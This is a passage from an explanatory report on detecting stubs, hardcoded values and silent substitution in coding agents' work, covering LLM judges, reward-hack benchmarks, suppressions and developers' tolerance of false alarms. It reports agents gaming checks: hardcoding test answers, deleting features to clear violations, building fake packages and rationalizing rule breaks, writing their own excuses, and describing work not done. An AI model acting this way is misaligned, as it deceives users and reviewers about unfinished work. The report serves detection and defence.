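Jin and Chen also propose a filter that checks a judge's objections by running the original program and the judge's corrected version on the same tests. If the judge replaces the flat price with one based on weight, the original will pass a test taken from the ticket and the corrected version will fail it, so the filter can reject the objection.

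### Judging a whole session

A judge can also read the complete record of an agent's work, including what the user wrote and how the agent replied. This should help detect silent substitution, because the record shows what the agent disclosed.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a test set of 517 sessions averaging about 26 messages each. In 268 sessions the agent cheats in one or more of 54 ways, and the other 249 are harmless. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, and three software engineers reviewed them, rejecting about a fifth. The instructions for the harmless sessions called for behaviour that a reader could easily mistake for cheating, so these sessions are useful for studying false alarms.

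The best judge, GPT-5.2 from December 2025, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare ten. This rate is a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for cheating and harmless sessions, not the share of cheating that the judge caught. The 45% is worse than tossing a coin, which would score about 50% on a set this evenly split.

A detector could score low and still raise few false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged sessions one at a time, it never flagged a harmless one, but its recall was very poor. Comparing sessions raised its score by 34 percentage points. Deshpande and colleagues also report that the judges unanimously flagged only 3.5% of the harmless sessions. Because that figure counts only sessions every judge flagged, a team that relied on one judge could see more false alarms.

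When the same model judged the same sessions three times, its verdicts agreed about 90% of the time. An agent whose change failed the check could therefore sometimes pass by resubmitting it.

Judges did best when the cheating was obvious in the code. They scored between 0.6 and 0.95 at naming the right category for most kinds of test tampering, but only between 0 and 0.4 for cheating that depended on context, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool. A search command, for example, looks the same whether the agent is looking up documentation or the answers.

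Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the judges' explanations and found errors that would matter for placeholders. The judges tended to dismiss inadequate implementations, including hardcoded values, as merely bad engineering, even when given a more explicit prompt. They also excused cheating if the user in the session had accepted the result. But a user who hasn't noticed a placeholder will naturally accept it, so acceptance is good evidence only if the user knew what was missing.

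The judges also cleared sessions in which the agent openly admitted a shortcoming, such as inefficient code. TRACE counts clearing them as an error, but a shortcoming that the agent admits is not a *silent* substitution. A team therefore could not use a judge's TRACE score to estimate how well the judge detects silent substitution.

### Checking every part of the request

Missing code is easy for a judge to overlook, since there is nothing in the change to draw attention to it. Suppose the shop asks for refunds by card, voucher and bank transfer, and the agent writes:

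```python
def refund(order, method):
    if method == "card":
        return card_provider.refund(order.payment_id)
    raise NotImplementedError(method)
```

If the existing tests only try card refunds, they all pass. TESTJACK, the system that wrote new tests for agents' benchmark solutions, has a rule for this situation, called a "stub with a tested veneer", where the functions that the tests call work but other parts of the requested feature are missing or are only stubs. The auditing agent must list every function, option and behaviour that the request names, and check that each one exists and works. Here the request names three kinds of refund, and two of them fail. If the shop had asked only for card refunds, the same code would pass.

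A solution can omit requested code without containing a stub or fixed value for a pattern search to find. Yao and colleagues examined one such solution, for a task to make Navidrome, a music server, keep track of the image files for each album. The request explicitly called for a new database column to store the files' paths. An agent using GPT-5.6 wrote code to find the images and added a field to the program's description of an album, but never created the column. The solution passed the official test, which checked only that the program had found a file called `cover.jpg`. The auditor's test set up a database in the normal way and looked for the column.

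TESTJACK takes two main precautions against false alarms. After the first agent has written a test, a second agent reviews it, treating the request as the only authority on what the code should do. It rejects any test for behaviour that nobody requested. A test then counts against a solution only if it meets three conditions:

- it checks something that the request requires
- the known correct solution passes it
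- the agent's solution fails it

The middle condition protects against a model that has misunderstood the request, because the correct solution would probably fail a mistaken test. But only benchmarks come with a correct solution. A shop that wants a new refund feature doesn't have one yet, so it would have to trust the model's interpretation of the request, and Jin and Chen's results show how often that interpretation can be wrong.

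The method is also fairly expensive. A full audit with GPT-5.5 works out at about $9 per solution, based on the costs Yao and colleagues report for three of their benchmarks. That may be acceptable for an important feature, but probably not for every small change.

### Reconstructing the request from the change

Sometimes the original request is not available, and a detector has only the proposed change with its title and summary. Meta's system for testing changes before they reach the shared code estimates the intention from these. Becker and colleagues describe the steps:

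1. A language model infers what the change is supposed to achieve.
2. It lists ways in which an attempt to do this could go wrong.
3. For each risk, it writes a faulty version of the old code.
4. It writes a test that the old code passes and the faulty version fails.
5. The system runs the test on the real change. If the test fails, the change may contain a bug.

A simpler version of the system does not infer the intention behind a change and treats the change itself as the faulty version. It found possible bugs in 4.0% of changes (26 of 654), compared with 7.9% (49 of 617) for the version that does infer the intention. Most of the test failures were false alarms. A test can fail, for example, because the programmer meant to change the behaviour.

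The team therefore sent 41 engineers a short message in September and October 2025, describing a change in behaviour and asking whether they had expected it. Eight of these cases were real bugs, and four of them would have caused serious failures. The other 33 questions were unnecessary, but engineers could dismiss each one in a few minutes. A typical question was whether an expression that used to be true should now be false, which the engineer could answer without reading the test.

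This method is of limited use against placeholders because every test must pass on the old code, which makes new features hard to check. The system could catch an agent that replaced a working price calculation with 5.00, but not one that wrote 5.00 in the shop's first version of `shipping_cost`.

The other limitation is that detectors infer the intention from the title and summary. An engineer's title and summary usually reflect the task, but a coding agent may write its own, and they may describe only the code it wrote, just as the names and comments in that code may. A detector for agents' work needs the original ticket or the user's instruction.

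### A second look at each alarm

A judge can review another tool's alarms and discard the false ones instead of searching for problems itself. Meta used three models for this (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) together with fixed rules. The models cut the number of candidates that people had to review by about 70%. When they classified an alarm as false, they were right more than 98% of the time, but Becker and colleagues point out that this means little because almost all the alarms were false.

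The rules came from a manual review of 600 candidates, in which the same kinds of false alarm recurred. Many had nothing to do with the change, such as a failure in the testing system or a badly built mock object. Others came from tests that required an irrelevant detail to match, such as the order of items or the number of times one function called another.

One rule discards alarms caused by a "not implemented" exception, on the assumption that the engineer almost certainly raised the exception on purpose to show that a function had a signature but no body yet. This is reasonable for engineers at Meta, who presumably know what they have left unfinished. But when a coding agent has just reported the job as done, the same rule would discard the most useful alarm. The rule also uses only the record of the test run, which doesn't show whether anyone requested an unfinished function.

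Some of Meta's other rules do use the stated intention. If it was to reorganise code or remove unused parts, they treat any change in behaviour as suspicious, since neither should affect what the program does. A similar rule for placeholders could accept a new `NotImplementedError` under a ticket called "Define the refund interface" but flag it under "Let customers get refunds".

Companies have also tried this kind of filtering on ordinary bug warnings. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, collected 433 warnings from the code checker that the Chinese technology company Tencent uses on its advertising software. Only 105 were real bugs, and developers spent 10 to 20 minutes on each warning. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1 as filters.

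With a simple prompt, the models removed only 26% to 52% of the false warnings and also discarded 16% to 38% of the real bugs. LLM4PFA, a method that did much better, first uses conventional program analysis to find the conditions that would cause the reported failure. An LLM agent then searches the code to check whether those conditions are possible. For example, a warning that dividing by the number of orders could fail is false if the function returns before the division when there are no orders.

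LLM4PFA removed 94% to 98% of the false warnings and kept 75% to 88% of the real bugs. Claude Opus 4 kept the most real bugs but still lost about one in eight. Across the methods whose costs Du and colleagues measured, a warning took at most two minutes and 12 cents to check.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a November study of the same task, also found that models filter warnings better when they have precise and complete code context. In a manual check of warnings from eight C and C++ projects, its method dismissed 37 of 43 confirmed false alarms. Two human experts could not decide about seven other warnings. The study also warns against relying on F1 in its main tests, because about 85% of those warnings were worth acting on, so a filter that kept nearly everything would score well.

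These filters had an easier task than a placeholder detector in one respect, because reading more of the code helps determine whether a program can divide by zero. A filter for placeholder alarms also needs the ticket.

### Permission as part of the request

Security scanners for agent skills are an example of detectors that give too little weight to purpose. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent to do a particular job. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested six scanners on 886 malicious skills and 591 harmless ones. The scanners look for malice rather than missing work, but like detectors of substituted code, they have to judge whether suspicious behaviour is what somebody wanted.

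The researchers examined 2,790 findings behind the scanners' false alarms. The largest group (36%) concerned access to credentials or local data. The scanners had not adequately checked whose data it was, whether the skill had permission to use it or where it went. One scanner blocked a phone-calling skill because it sent an access key to the calling service. But that service had issued the key, and the skill logs in by sending it back.

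Giving the model a description of the skill's purpose only partly solves the problem. One scanner has a separate step that compares each skill's description and permissions with its behaviour. Together, all the scanners reported 345 mismatches of this kind, and 39% of those reports were wrong or poorly supported. Most of the rest were real but harmless, such as an exaggerated description or a missing list of permissions.

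The choice of model also made a large difference to the false alarm rate. The scanner with the best overall result, skill-vetter, wrongly blocked 6.3% of the harmless skills with Qwen3.6 and 30.8% with GPT-5.4, though it caught about the same share of malicious skills with both. A team that replaces the model behind its detector therefore has to measure false alarms again, even if the new model is better at most other things.

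Considering the purpose can also make a detector too forgiving. Skill-vetter missed malicious skills mostly because the model identified the threat and then explained it away. Similarly, a judge that has learned to look for good reasons behind fixed values may find one for the agent's 5.00. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's prompts to address the errors they found, and its average F1 improved in eight of nine settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points.

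### When the request itself is unclear

Most of the errors so far happened when the request was clear enough for a careful person to apply. Vague or contradictory requests cause a different kind of error, which even a better judge might not be able to avoid.

*EvilGenie* includes nine ambiguous problems. In some, several answers were valid but the tests accepted only one. In others, a test contradicted the problem statement. Codex hardcoded answers to four of the nine, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. Some of the problems were practically impossible to pass any other way.

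GPT-5 judged the 18 solutions to these problems by Codex and Claude Code and made four errors, compared with one error on 290 solutions to the unambiguous problems. Two of the four were false alarms on solutions that calculated the right answer but hardcoded the number of decimal places that the tests expected. The other two were misses, both involving a problem with an incorrect test. The judge had not seen the tests, so code written to satisfy the incorrect one could look like an honest mistake.

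Showing the judge the tests might have prevented the misses, but it would not have resolved the false alarms. An agent that matches the tests' number of decimals is following one part of its instructions on a choice that another part leaves open. Gabor and colleagues accept that nearly all of GPT-5's supposed errors on these problems were defensible.

TESTJACK separates unclear requests from bad solutions. If the auditor can quote a sentence that states a requirement, every solution that violates it is at fault. If the requirement is only implied, the system checks how many of the tested models missed it. A model missed it if most of the model's otherwise successful solutions fail the test for that requirement. When more than half of the models missed it, TESTJACK treats the request as unclear and does not count the failures against the solutions.

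By this standard, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, one of the benchmarks, had an unclear request, even though they were written specially for the benchmark. One task, about a window that displays a growing log, required a property called `is_following_end` without defining it. The name could mean that the user is looking at the end of the log, or that the window will also scroll automatically when new lines arrive. The reference solution used the second meaning, but all 30 audited solutions used the first. The official tests never checked a case where the two differed. Yao and colleagues point out that one more sentence, with an example, would have removed the doubt.

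Other models can be a poor guide to what a request implies. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that agents may recognise a requirement and skip it anyway, because work that the tests don't check seldom earns credit. If most agents leave the same difficult part of a feature as a stub, and the request only implies that part, the rule won't flag any of those stubs.

A judge for everyday use should therefore be able to answer "unclear from the request" as well as yes or no, an option Jin and Chen's judges did not have. For a ticket as vague as "Add shipping costs", the useful response is to ask the shop. Meta's engineers could usually deal with a short question in a few minutes, and the shop could add its answer to the ticket, where the next judge would find it.

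## How can a stub be declared intentional, and by whom?

An LLM judge can recognize an intentional stub much more easily if somebody has already written down that they want one. Programmers can record this in many places, from the function body to the ticket.

A declaration can disclose that work is missing or give permission for it to be missing. Anyone who knows the code, including the agent that wrote it, can disclose the missing work, but only a person with authority over the request can permit it. Without that permission, a disclosed stub is still incomplete work.

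### Stubs that fail loudly

The simplest way to declare a stub intentional is to make it raise an error when called. A `shipping_cost` stub that raises an error can't silently return a charge of 5.00. Languages differ in whether this error means "not yet" or "never supported".

Rust offers two versions. According to Rust's *Macro unimplemented*, `todo!` conveys an intention to write the code later, while `unimplemented!` makes no claim about that. The shop's bike courier could use one of each:

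```rust
impl Carrier for BikeCourier {
    fn quote(&self, order: &Order) -> f64 {
        todo!("SHOP-431: waiting for the courier's price list")
    }
    fn customs_form(&self, order: &Order) -> Form {
        unimplemented!("bike deliveries never cross a border")
    }
}
```

`todo!` and `unimplemented!` both satisfy the compiler, and both stop the program if it reaches them. A tool can treat every `todo!` as unfinished work, but an `unimplemented!` may not be permanent, and the reason the code is missing is given only in the message after it.

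Kotlin's `TODO()` function marks code as not yet implemented. It accepts a reason and always throws a `NotImplementedError`, according to Kotlin's *TODO*. The exception indicates that a method body "remains to be implemented", according to Kotlin's *NotImplementedError*.

Python's exception of the same name is less specific. Real Python lists several uses for it, including base-class methods that subclasses must implement and placeholders for future code. Programmers also raise it for operations that will never make sense for a class. In the forum thread *The `todo` macro in Rust*, one participant cited a Python `NotImplementedError` as typical of code that nobody is supposed to remove.

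Klocwork's *PY3.W0223*, a rule taken from the Python checker Pylint, warns when a concrete class doesn't override a base-class method that raises `NotImplementedError`. But the override in the rule's own example of corrected code contains only `pass`, so passing the check shows only that an override exists.

Java programmers can mark a method as never supported by adding the annotation `@DoNotCall` as well as making it throw an exception. Error Prone's *DoNotCallSuggester* recommends the annotation for methods that always throw. Error Prone can then report calls to the method during compilation, but it can miss calls made through a general interface, where the compiler can't determine which class will receive the call.

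Loud stubs are easy to find, but finding them doesn't show whether anyone wanted them. Xygeni's *Not Implemented Declaration* reports every `TODO()` in production Kotlin code as a serious fault, because any call to it crashes the program. It would report a stub that the requester had asked for too. Other code can also make a loud stub silent again:

```python
try:
    price = shipping_cost(order)
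except Exception:
    price = 5.00
```

A detector that finds a loud stub should therefore check whether its callers catch the error and carry on with an invented value.

### Reasons and tickets

A comment can explain why a function is a stub, but some comments explain very little. *TODO* (2026) examines 81 comments in which developers admitted to problems in code that an LLM had helped write. One reads "TODO fix this ChatGPT created code", which doesn't identify the problem. Another describes a "Skeleton of tests written by ChatGPT" and says somebody still has to write the tests. A tool could check whether the tests are still missing, but it couldn't tell from the comment whether anyone had agreed to the delay.

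A ticket number is more useful because the ticket exists outside the code. For the bike courier's `quote`, a tool can look up SHOP-431 and check that it is open and concerns the courier's prices. If someone closes the ticket while the `todo!` is still there, the tool should raise an alarm, since either the work or the ticket needs attention.

The tool should also check who opened the ticket and when. An agent with access to the team's tracker can leave a function empty, open a ticket to finish it later and cite that ticket in the code. That disclosure is helpful, but no one other than the agent has approved the stub. The ticket counts as permission if a person opened it before the work began or approved the delay afterwards.

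### Suppressions and how they age

A suppression silences one alarm, as Picard's comment did for the default priority. Mypy normally reports a function that promises a number and has an empty body, but not here:

```python
def refund_amount(case: ReturnCase) -> float:  # type: ignore[empty-body]
    pass
```

The name in brackets limits the suppression to one kind of error. Without it, the comment silences every mypy error on that line. mypy's *Error codes* describes a setting that makes the name required. Some other tools, including the Java bug finder SpotBugs, also provide a field for a justification.

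In practice, a suppression is weak evidence that the alarm was false. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) examined samples of suppressions from Java projects that used SpotBugs or its predecessor, FindBugs. They judged that only 5% of the suppressions in settings files and 4% of those in the code covered false positives. Another 27% in settings files and 34% in the code covered real problems that developers had left for later. Most of the rest covered warnings that fitted the tool's description but didn't call for a change, for example because they were in test code.

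Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, attributed a much larger share, 34.4%, to false positives. Much of the difference comes from how the studies define false positives. Liargkovas and Spinellis's team counted warnings based on a tool's wrong assumption separately, and adding these to their false positives gives 45% and 38%. Only 15 of the 459 reasons Hu and colleagues recorded concerned work in progress, so suppressions have mostly served purposes other than declaring stubs.

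Suppressions also outlive their purpose. In ten Python projects, Hu and colleagues found that 952 of 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) no longer silenced anything. These leftovers can hide later errors. If the shop's programmers finish `refund_amount` but leave the comment in place, and an agent later empties the function again, mypy won't report the empty body because the comment written for the earlier stub still suppresses the error.

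Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which an existing suppression had probably hidden later warnings by accident. In one, a comment at the top of a file initially covered three warnings and later hid 56 more, all at least 264 lines below it. In 36 of the 59 cases, someone other than the person who added the suppression edited the file when the new warnings appeared.

Tools can look for suppressions that no longer suppress anything. JetBrains has an inspection for this called *Redundant suppression*, and Joelsson (2025), in *RFR*, a code-review thread for Java's developers, quotes a proposal for a similar compiler warning. A team that uses suppressions to permit stubs could run such a check on every change and delete each suppression along with its stub.

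### Two permitted stubs and a third

The requester can avoid most of these difficulties by listing the permitted stubs in the request. Suppose the shop's ticket reads: "Add returns. Check the 30-day limit and calculate the refund. Leave `print_label` and `notify_warehouse` as stubs, because the warehouse team will write them under SHOP-412." The agent delivers this file, `returns.py`:

```python
from datetime import timedelta

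def can_return(order, today):
    return today <= order.delivered + timedelta(days=30)

def print_label(case):
    raise NotImplementedError("Warehouse team, SHOP-412")

def notify_warehouse(case):
    raise NotImplementedError("Warehouse team, SHOP-412")

def refund_amount(case):
    raise NotImplementedError("Warehouse team, SHOP-412")
```

All three stubs fail loudly, give a reason and cite an open ticket. A check for any of those things would accept all three or reject all three. This check uses the list instead:

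```python
import ast

PERMITTED = {"print_label", "notify_warehouse"}

def is_stub(function):
    last = function.body[-1]
    return (isinstance(last, ast.Raise)
            and "NotImplementedError" in ast.unparse(last))

tree = ast.parse(open("returns.py").read())
stubs = {node.name for node in ast.walk(tree)
         if isinstance(node, ast.FunctionDef) and is_stub(node)}

print(stubs - PERMITTED)    # {'refund_amount'}
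print(PERMITTED - stubs)    # set()
```

The script collects every function that ends by raising `NotImplementedError` and removes the permitted names. That leaves `refund_amount`, which the ticket required the agent to write. The last line checks for permitted stubs that are missing or that the agent has filled in, perhaps duplicating the warehouse team's work, and finds none.

The list only records which stubs the requester allowed. The script would miss a `refund_amount` that returned 0.0, so the team would need to give it the findings of a broader detector. The agent could also leave other work undone under a permitted name, for example by moving the refund calculation into `notify_warehouse`. A good list therefore describes the work that each stub may leave undone.

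Deleting `refund_amount` would also clear the alarm, and agents sometimes respond to criticism this way. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted violations of project rules in 25 pull requests and had three Claude models repair them, each making 125 attempts. The largest model, working alone, got rid of the violation by removing the new feature 44 times, usually by deleting a file. It did so 17 times when it received findings from a commercial checker made by Wynter's company, and not at all when the checker also looked for deleted files. For the shop, a test that returns an item and checks for a specific refund would expose both the deletion and the 0.0.

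The agent must not be able to edit the list. Wynter made the projects' rule files read-only for the agents. A team could do the same with the list, or have the check read it from the ticket.

### When the agent writes its own excuse

An agent that leaves a stub can also write the comment, suppression or ticket that excuses it. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) recorded agents creating such excuses. The agents had to get a project's tests to pass, but the project needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain, so a passing test meant that the agent had built a fake package or changed the tests.

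In one experiment, agents used stubs in all 16 runs when no rule prohibited them. When the prompt prohibited stubs and told the agent to report the problem instead, agents still used them in 15 of 24 runs. In the logs, agents recalled the rule and then rationalized breaking it. One described its fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround", which would look acceptable in the justification field of a suppression.

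Some systems deliberately let agents decide which warnings to suppress. In *CodeCureAgent* (2025), one part of the system decides whether a warning is false, and another then writes the suppression. The agents in *AgenticTyper* (2026) also suppress type errors that they can't fix without changing the program's behaviour. They mark suspected bugs for human review, but they still decide which errors look like bugs.

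The safest policy is to treat anything the agent writes as disclosure only. A merge gate can enforce this by ignoring suppressions and explanatory comments added in the same change as the stub. It can also list new suppressions for a person to read, much as JetBrains' *Inspection suppression annotation* reports every suppression it finds.

Agents disclose more honestly when they have an alternative to faking the work. Matter tested this on a simpler agent with two models, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. A tool for reporting problems had no effect by itself, and neither model used it. Adding a general policy against cheating helped only Luna, which cheated in 5 of 16 runs while Qwen cheated in all 16. After Matter added a line specifically prohibiting the replacement of missing packages, Luna's count fell to 0 and Qwen's to 2. Neither model cheated when the prompt itself contained the prohibition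 and a report ended the run.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) evaluated a similar combination on eight models and nine programming problems with faulty tests. A policy and a reporting tool together reduced cheating from 23.6% of runs to 5.3%, with no detectable increase in cost or drop in problems solved. In both experiments something outside the agent's control was broken, so the results may not carry over to work that is merely tedious. But they suggest that a team's instructions should mention stubs and fixed values by name and give the agent somewhere to report them.

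### What pull requests leave out

A pull request's description is the natural place for that report, because reviewers read it before the code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents generally describe their edits coherently in pull requests. A description announcing that the shop now calculates refunds would be an exception, one of the unfulfilled claims that Gong and colleagues often found.

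The rate of serious mismatches ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Copilot opens its pull request before doing the work, so some of its descriptions may be plans it never carried out. Of the mismatched descriptions that Gong and colleagues classified by hand, 22.0% instead left out significant changes.

Reviewers seem to notice many of these problems. Maintainers accepted 115 of the 406 badly mismatched pull requests (28.3%), compared with 80.0% of the others. The mismatched ones they accepted also took longer to merge, at 55.8 hours on average against 16.0. The mismatch may not have been the reason for every rejection or delay, because an agent that describes its work badly may also do it badly.

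A fixed field in the description would make the agent's statement easier to check. Say the shop's template contains the line "Stubs in this change:". A tool can compare the agent's answer with the stubs it finds and with the ticket's list:

| Stub in the code | On the ticket's list | In the description | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print_label` | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| `notify_warehouse` | Yes | No | Accept, and correct the description |
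| `refund_amount` | No | Yes | Ask the requester |
| `refund_amount` | No | No | Report a silent substitution |

In both of the last two rows, the requester still has to decide whether to accept the missing refund.

### Permission before and after the work

A requester who lists the stubs beforehand knows what they want but can't foresee every obstacle. For example, they won't list a stub for voucher refunds if they don't yet know that the payment provider can't refund vouchers. A reviewer can judge the actual code afterwards, but may not know what the requester wanted and may be under pressure to approve nearly finished work.

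| Who declares the stub | What they know best | What the declaration provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author, often an agent | What is missing and why | Disclosure | The author can excuse its own omission |
| The requester, beforehand | What the work is for | Permission | Can't foresee every obstacle |
| A reviewer, afterwards | What the change contains | Permission, if the requester has delegated it | May approve whatever is already there |

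GitHub's push protection, which blocks changes that contain secrets (passwords or access keys), shows how approval afterwards can work. According to GitHub's *About push protection for repositories and organizations*, a contributor who wants to bypass a block must choose one of three reasons: the secret is used in tests, the detection is a false positive, or the contributor will fix it later. The first two reasons produce a closed alert. The third leaves the alert open, and GitHub notifies the author and the repository's administrators.

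A placeholder detector could offer similar choices. Choosing "The ticket asks for this stub" would close the alarm, while choosing "I'll finish it later" would keep it open until somebody wrote the code. But the contributor chooses the reason, and the reasons that close the alarm are the most convenient, so the detector should check any claim about the ticket against the ticket.

By default, anyone who can write to a repository can bypass the block. GitHub's *About delegated bypass for push protection* describes a stricter option, in which bypass requests go to a chosen group of reviewers and expire if nobody answers within seven days. *Resolving GitHub security alerts*, from Defra, the British environment department, requires approval for dismissing an alert as well as for bypassing a block.

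Once a reviewer has approved a secret, the contributor can also include it in future changes, which would not suit stubs. For example, permission to leave `refund_amount` empty during development should expire before customers can request refunds, and the reviewer should record that limit in the ticket.

### What a question costs

When the request doesn't mention stubs, the agent can ask. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) defines the value of a question as the expected loss without clarification minus the cost of clarification.

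If there is a 40% chance that the shop behind the ticket "Add shipping costs" doesn't want a flat price, and replacing one later would take three hours, the expected loss is 0.4 × 180, or 72 minutes. If the question takes up 15 minutes of the shop's time, including the interruption, asking saves 57 minutes on average. For the wording of a button, with a 10% chance of being wrong and a five-minute correction, the expected loss is half a minute, so the agent should choose without asking. The formula slightly overstates the benefit of asking, because it assumes that the answer removes all of the loss, and a vague answer won't.

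*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 coding tasks with missing information, warns that excess questions waste the user's effort and can bring in irrelevant information. The instructions for the questioning agent in *SWE-Clar* (2026) are a sensible model. The agent should inspect the existing code first, then preferably raise one decision per message instead of opening with a general questionnaire, and suggest options where that helps. For the returns module, it might ask: "The ticket allows stubs for labels and warehouse notices. I can't calculate refunds without the voucher rules. Can you send them, or should I leave refunds out for now?" Like the engineers at Meta, the requester could probably answer in a few minutes.

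Letting a model ask a person to intervene can also reduce cheating. Matter cites results from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written task. On its larger tasks, telling GPT-5 to stop and report the conflict reduced cheating from 66% to 54%, while letting it request human intervention reduced it to 9%.

The biggest drawback may be the wait, especially if the agent works overnight while the requester is asleep. Meanwhile, the agent can finish `can_return`, leave `refund_amount` raising an error, and put the question at the top of the pull request. If the requester replies in the morning that refunds can wait, that answer should go in the ticket, and `refund_amount` becomes the third name on the list.

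## Why do developers abandon detectors that are often wrong?

When a detector flags an intentional stub, a developer spends a few minutes checking it, even if the ticket permits the stub. If this happens often, developers may stop reading the alarms. Most of the evidence comes from static analysis tools, which look for faults in code without running it. The older studies did not include placeholder detectors, which are newer, but busy programmers have to check the alarms from both kinds of tool.

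### Twenty interviews and a survey

*Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) reports on interviews with 20 developers. Sixteen worked at a large company, and four were graduate students with industry experience. In 40 to 60 minutes, each developer described past experiences with static analysis tools, worked through some warnings (usually from FindBugs, a bug finder for Java) and suggested how to design a better tool.

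All 20 developers interviewed thought the tools were worth using, but 14 complained about their output, including false positives and the number of warnings. One described a long list from FindBugs as "a bunch of junk to sift through". Nineteen found the results hard to understand, and 17 had trouble adapting the tools to their needs. Some said that false alarms would bother them less if the tools presented their results better. The interviews therefore show that false alarms put developers off, but not how much they matter compared with other factors.

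One developer in the interviews wanted to record a judgement about a warning instead of just dismissing it, such as that it isn't a problem now but could become one under certain conditions. This would suit intentional stubs well. The empty function behind the shop's `carrier-dates` flag, for example, does no harm until somebody turns on the flag.

Johnson and colleagues give no figure for how many false alarms developers will tolerate. Christakis and Bird (2016) asked Microsoft developers about this in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*. They tested their questions on five developers, sent a draft survey to 100 more, and sent the final version to 2,000 chosen at random, of whom 375 replied.

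| Share of alarms that are false | Developers who would accept it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 20% | 24% |

More than half of these developers wanted a precision above 85%, meaning fewer than 15% of alarms would be false. The example detector from the first section, with four false alarms out of 12, would satisfy at most a quarter of them.

Developers stated these preferences in a survey, and their other answers complicate them. When Christakis and Bird made developers choose, 49.3% preferred fewer false alarms and 50.7% preferred finding more real bugs. Only 9% of the developers had used an analyser and then stopped. Their most common reasons were that the team no longer required it (24%), that they couldn't find one that met their needs (21%), and that they had moved to a team or company that didn't use one (18%).

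Christakis and Bird conclude that high false positive rates lead to disuse. Their ranking of complaints gives this some support, with false alarms third, behind unwanted default rules and badly written warnings. Developers whose team requires an analyser can't easily stop running it, but they can still give up on it by not reading its reports. One respondent wrote that many people ignored their team's analyser because of its false positives.

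### What Google counts as a false positive

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three attempts to get Google's engineers to use FindBugs. In 2006, a small team put the results on a web page, which few engineers visited. The team then sorted the warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. Finally, it posted warnings as comments on proposed changes, but developers lost confidence in these comments because so many were unhelpful. Each person could also hide different warnings, so colleagues saw different results. Google dropped the comments in 2011, when it replaced its review software.

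*Tricorder*, by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, reports that by 2014 only 35 developers at Google used the command-line version of FindBugs, and 20 of them used it just once. False alarms were one cause, and another was that developers had to run that version as a separate step.

After this experience, Google's tool builders began to count *effective* false positives, which are alarms that don't lead the developer to take any positive action. An alarm can be wrong without being an effective false positive, or correct and still be one. For example, a Java hash table, which stores values under keys, has a method called `contains` that searches the values, although programmers often expect it to search the keys. One of Google's checks flags every use of it. If a programmer did mean to search the values, the alarm is wrong, but the programmer may still be glad to switch to the clearer name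 `containsValue`, in which case the alarm is not an effective false positive.

By contrast, another of Google's checks gave correct warnings that developers thought were wrong. It covered a function that inserts values into a text wherever the marker `%s` appears. Similar functions accept other markers, but this one doesn't, so when developers used them, the check warned that they had supplied too many values. About once a week, somebody reported this warning as a mistake because the number of markers matched the number of values. The team rewrote the warning to state that the function accepts only `%s`, and the reports stopped.

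A correct warning that the developer misunderstands counts as a failure because, as with a false alarm, the developer fixes nothing and trusts the tool less. In a book chapter on static analysis, Google adds that people react the same way to accurate warnings about things that don't matter. Counting misunderstood warnings as failures also makes the tool builder responsible for them, which is practical because rewriting one message is easier than educating thousands of developers. Misread messages accounted for 75% of the bug reports that developers filed against one of Google's analyses.

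The wording of a placeholder alarm matters for the same reason. If the message for `shipping_cost` is "This function returns a constant", a programmer at the shop may reply that it's supposed to. A better message is "The ticket specifies the carrier's rates, but this function returns 5.00 for every order." The programmer can compare the two statements without guessing what triggered the alarm.

### How Tricorder removed poor analyses

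Google built the Tricorder platform after its attempts with FindBugs. Tricorder runs many analysers on each proposed change and posts their findings as review comments. To join the platform, an analyser had to produce findings that developers would consider real issues at least 90% of the time. Google estimated this rate beforehand by running the analyser on existing code and checking a sample of the findings by hand. Sadowski, the lead author of both papers, admits choosing the 10% limit on effective false positives "somewhat arbitrarily", but it seemed to satisfy developers and matched the limits at other companies.

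Once an analyser was running, developers' clicks determined whether it stayed. Anyone who disliked a finding could click "Not useful". A reviewer who agreed with it could click "Please fix", and the change's author could click "Apply fix" if the analyser had proposed a correction. Tricorder's team calculated a rate from these clicks:

```text
not-useful rate = Not useful / (Not useful + Please fix + Apply fix)
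```

Suppose an analyser receives 12 clicks on "Not useful", 70 on "Please fix" and 18 on "Apply fix". Its "Not useful" rate is 12%. Google put an analyser on probation if this rate was 10% or more, and its author had to show progress. Google could switch the analyser off immediately if the rate was above 25%, though the team usually helped the author to repair it.

DocComments, an analyser that looks for errors in the documentation of Java code, went through this process twice in 2014. It began on probation, and its author brought the rate below 10%. In week 24 a new bug in the analyser caused a sharp rise in "Not useful" clicks. The author traced the bug using the click records and the developers' reports, and released a fix in week 33.

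Feedback like this only helps if it reaches the analyser's author. Google's review software originally let each developer hide findings from a particular analyser. When Google removed that option, developers' complaints immediately exposed faults that had gone unreported. The C++ style checker, for example, had also been checking files in another language, Objective-C. Google switched off the HTML checker for everyone because it was so rarely helpful that most developers who wrote HTML had hidden its findings.

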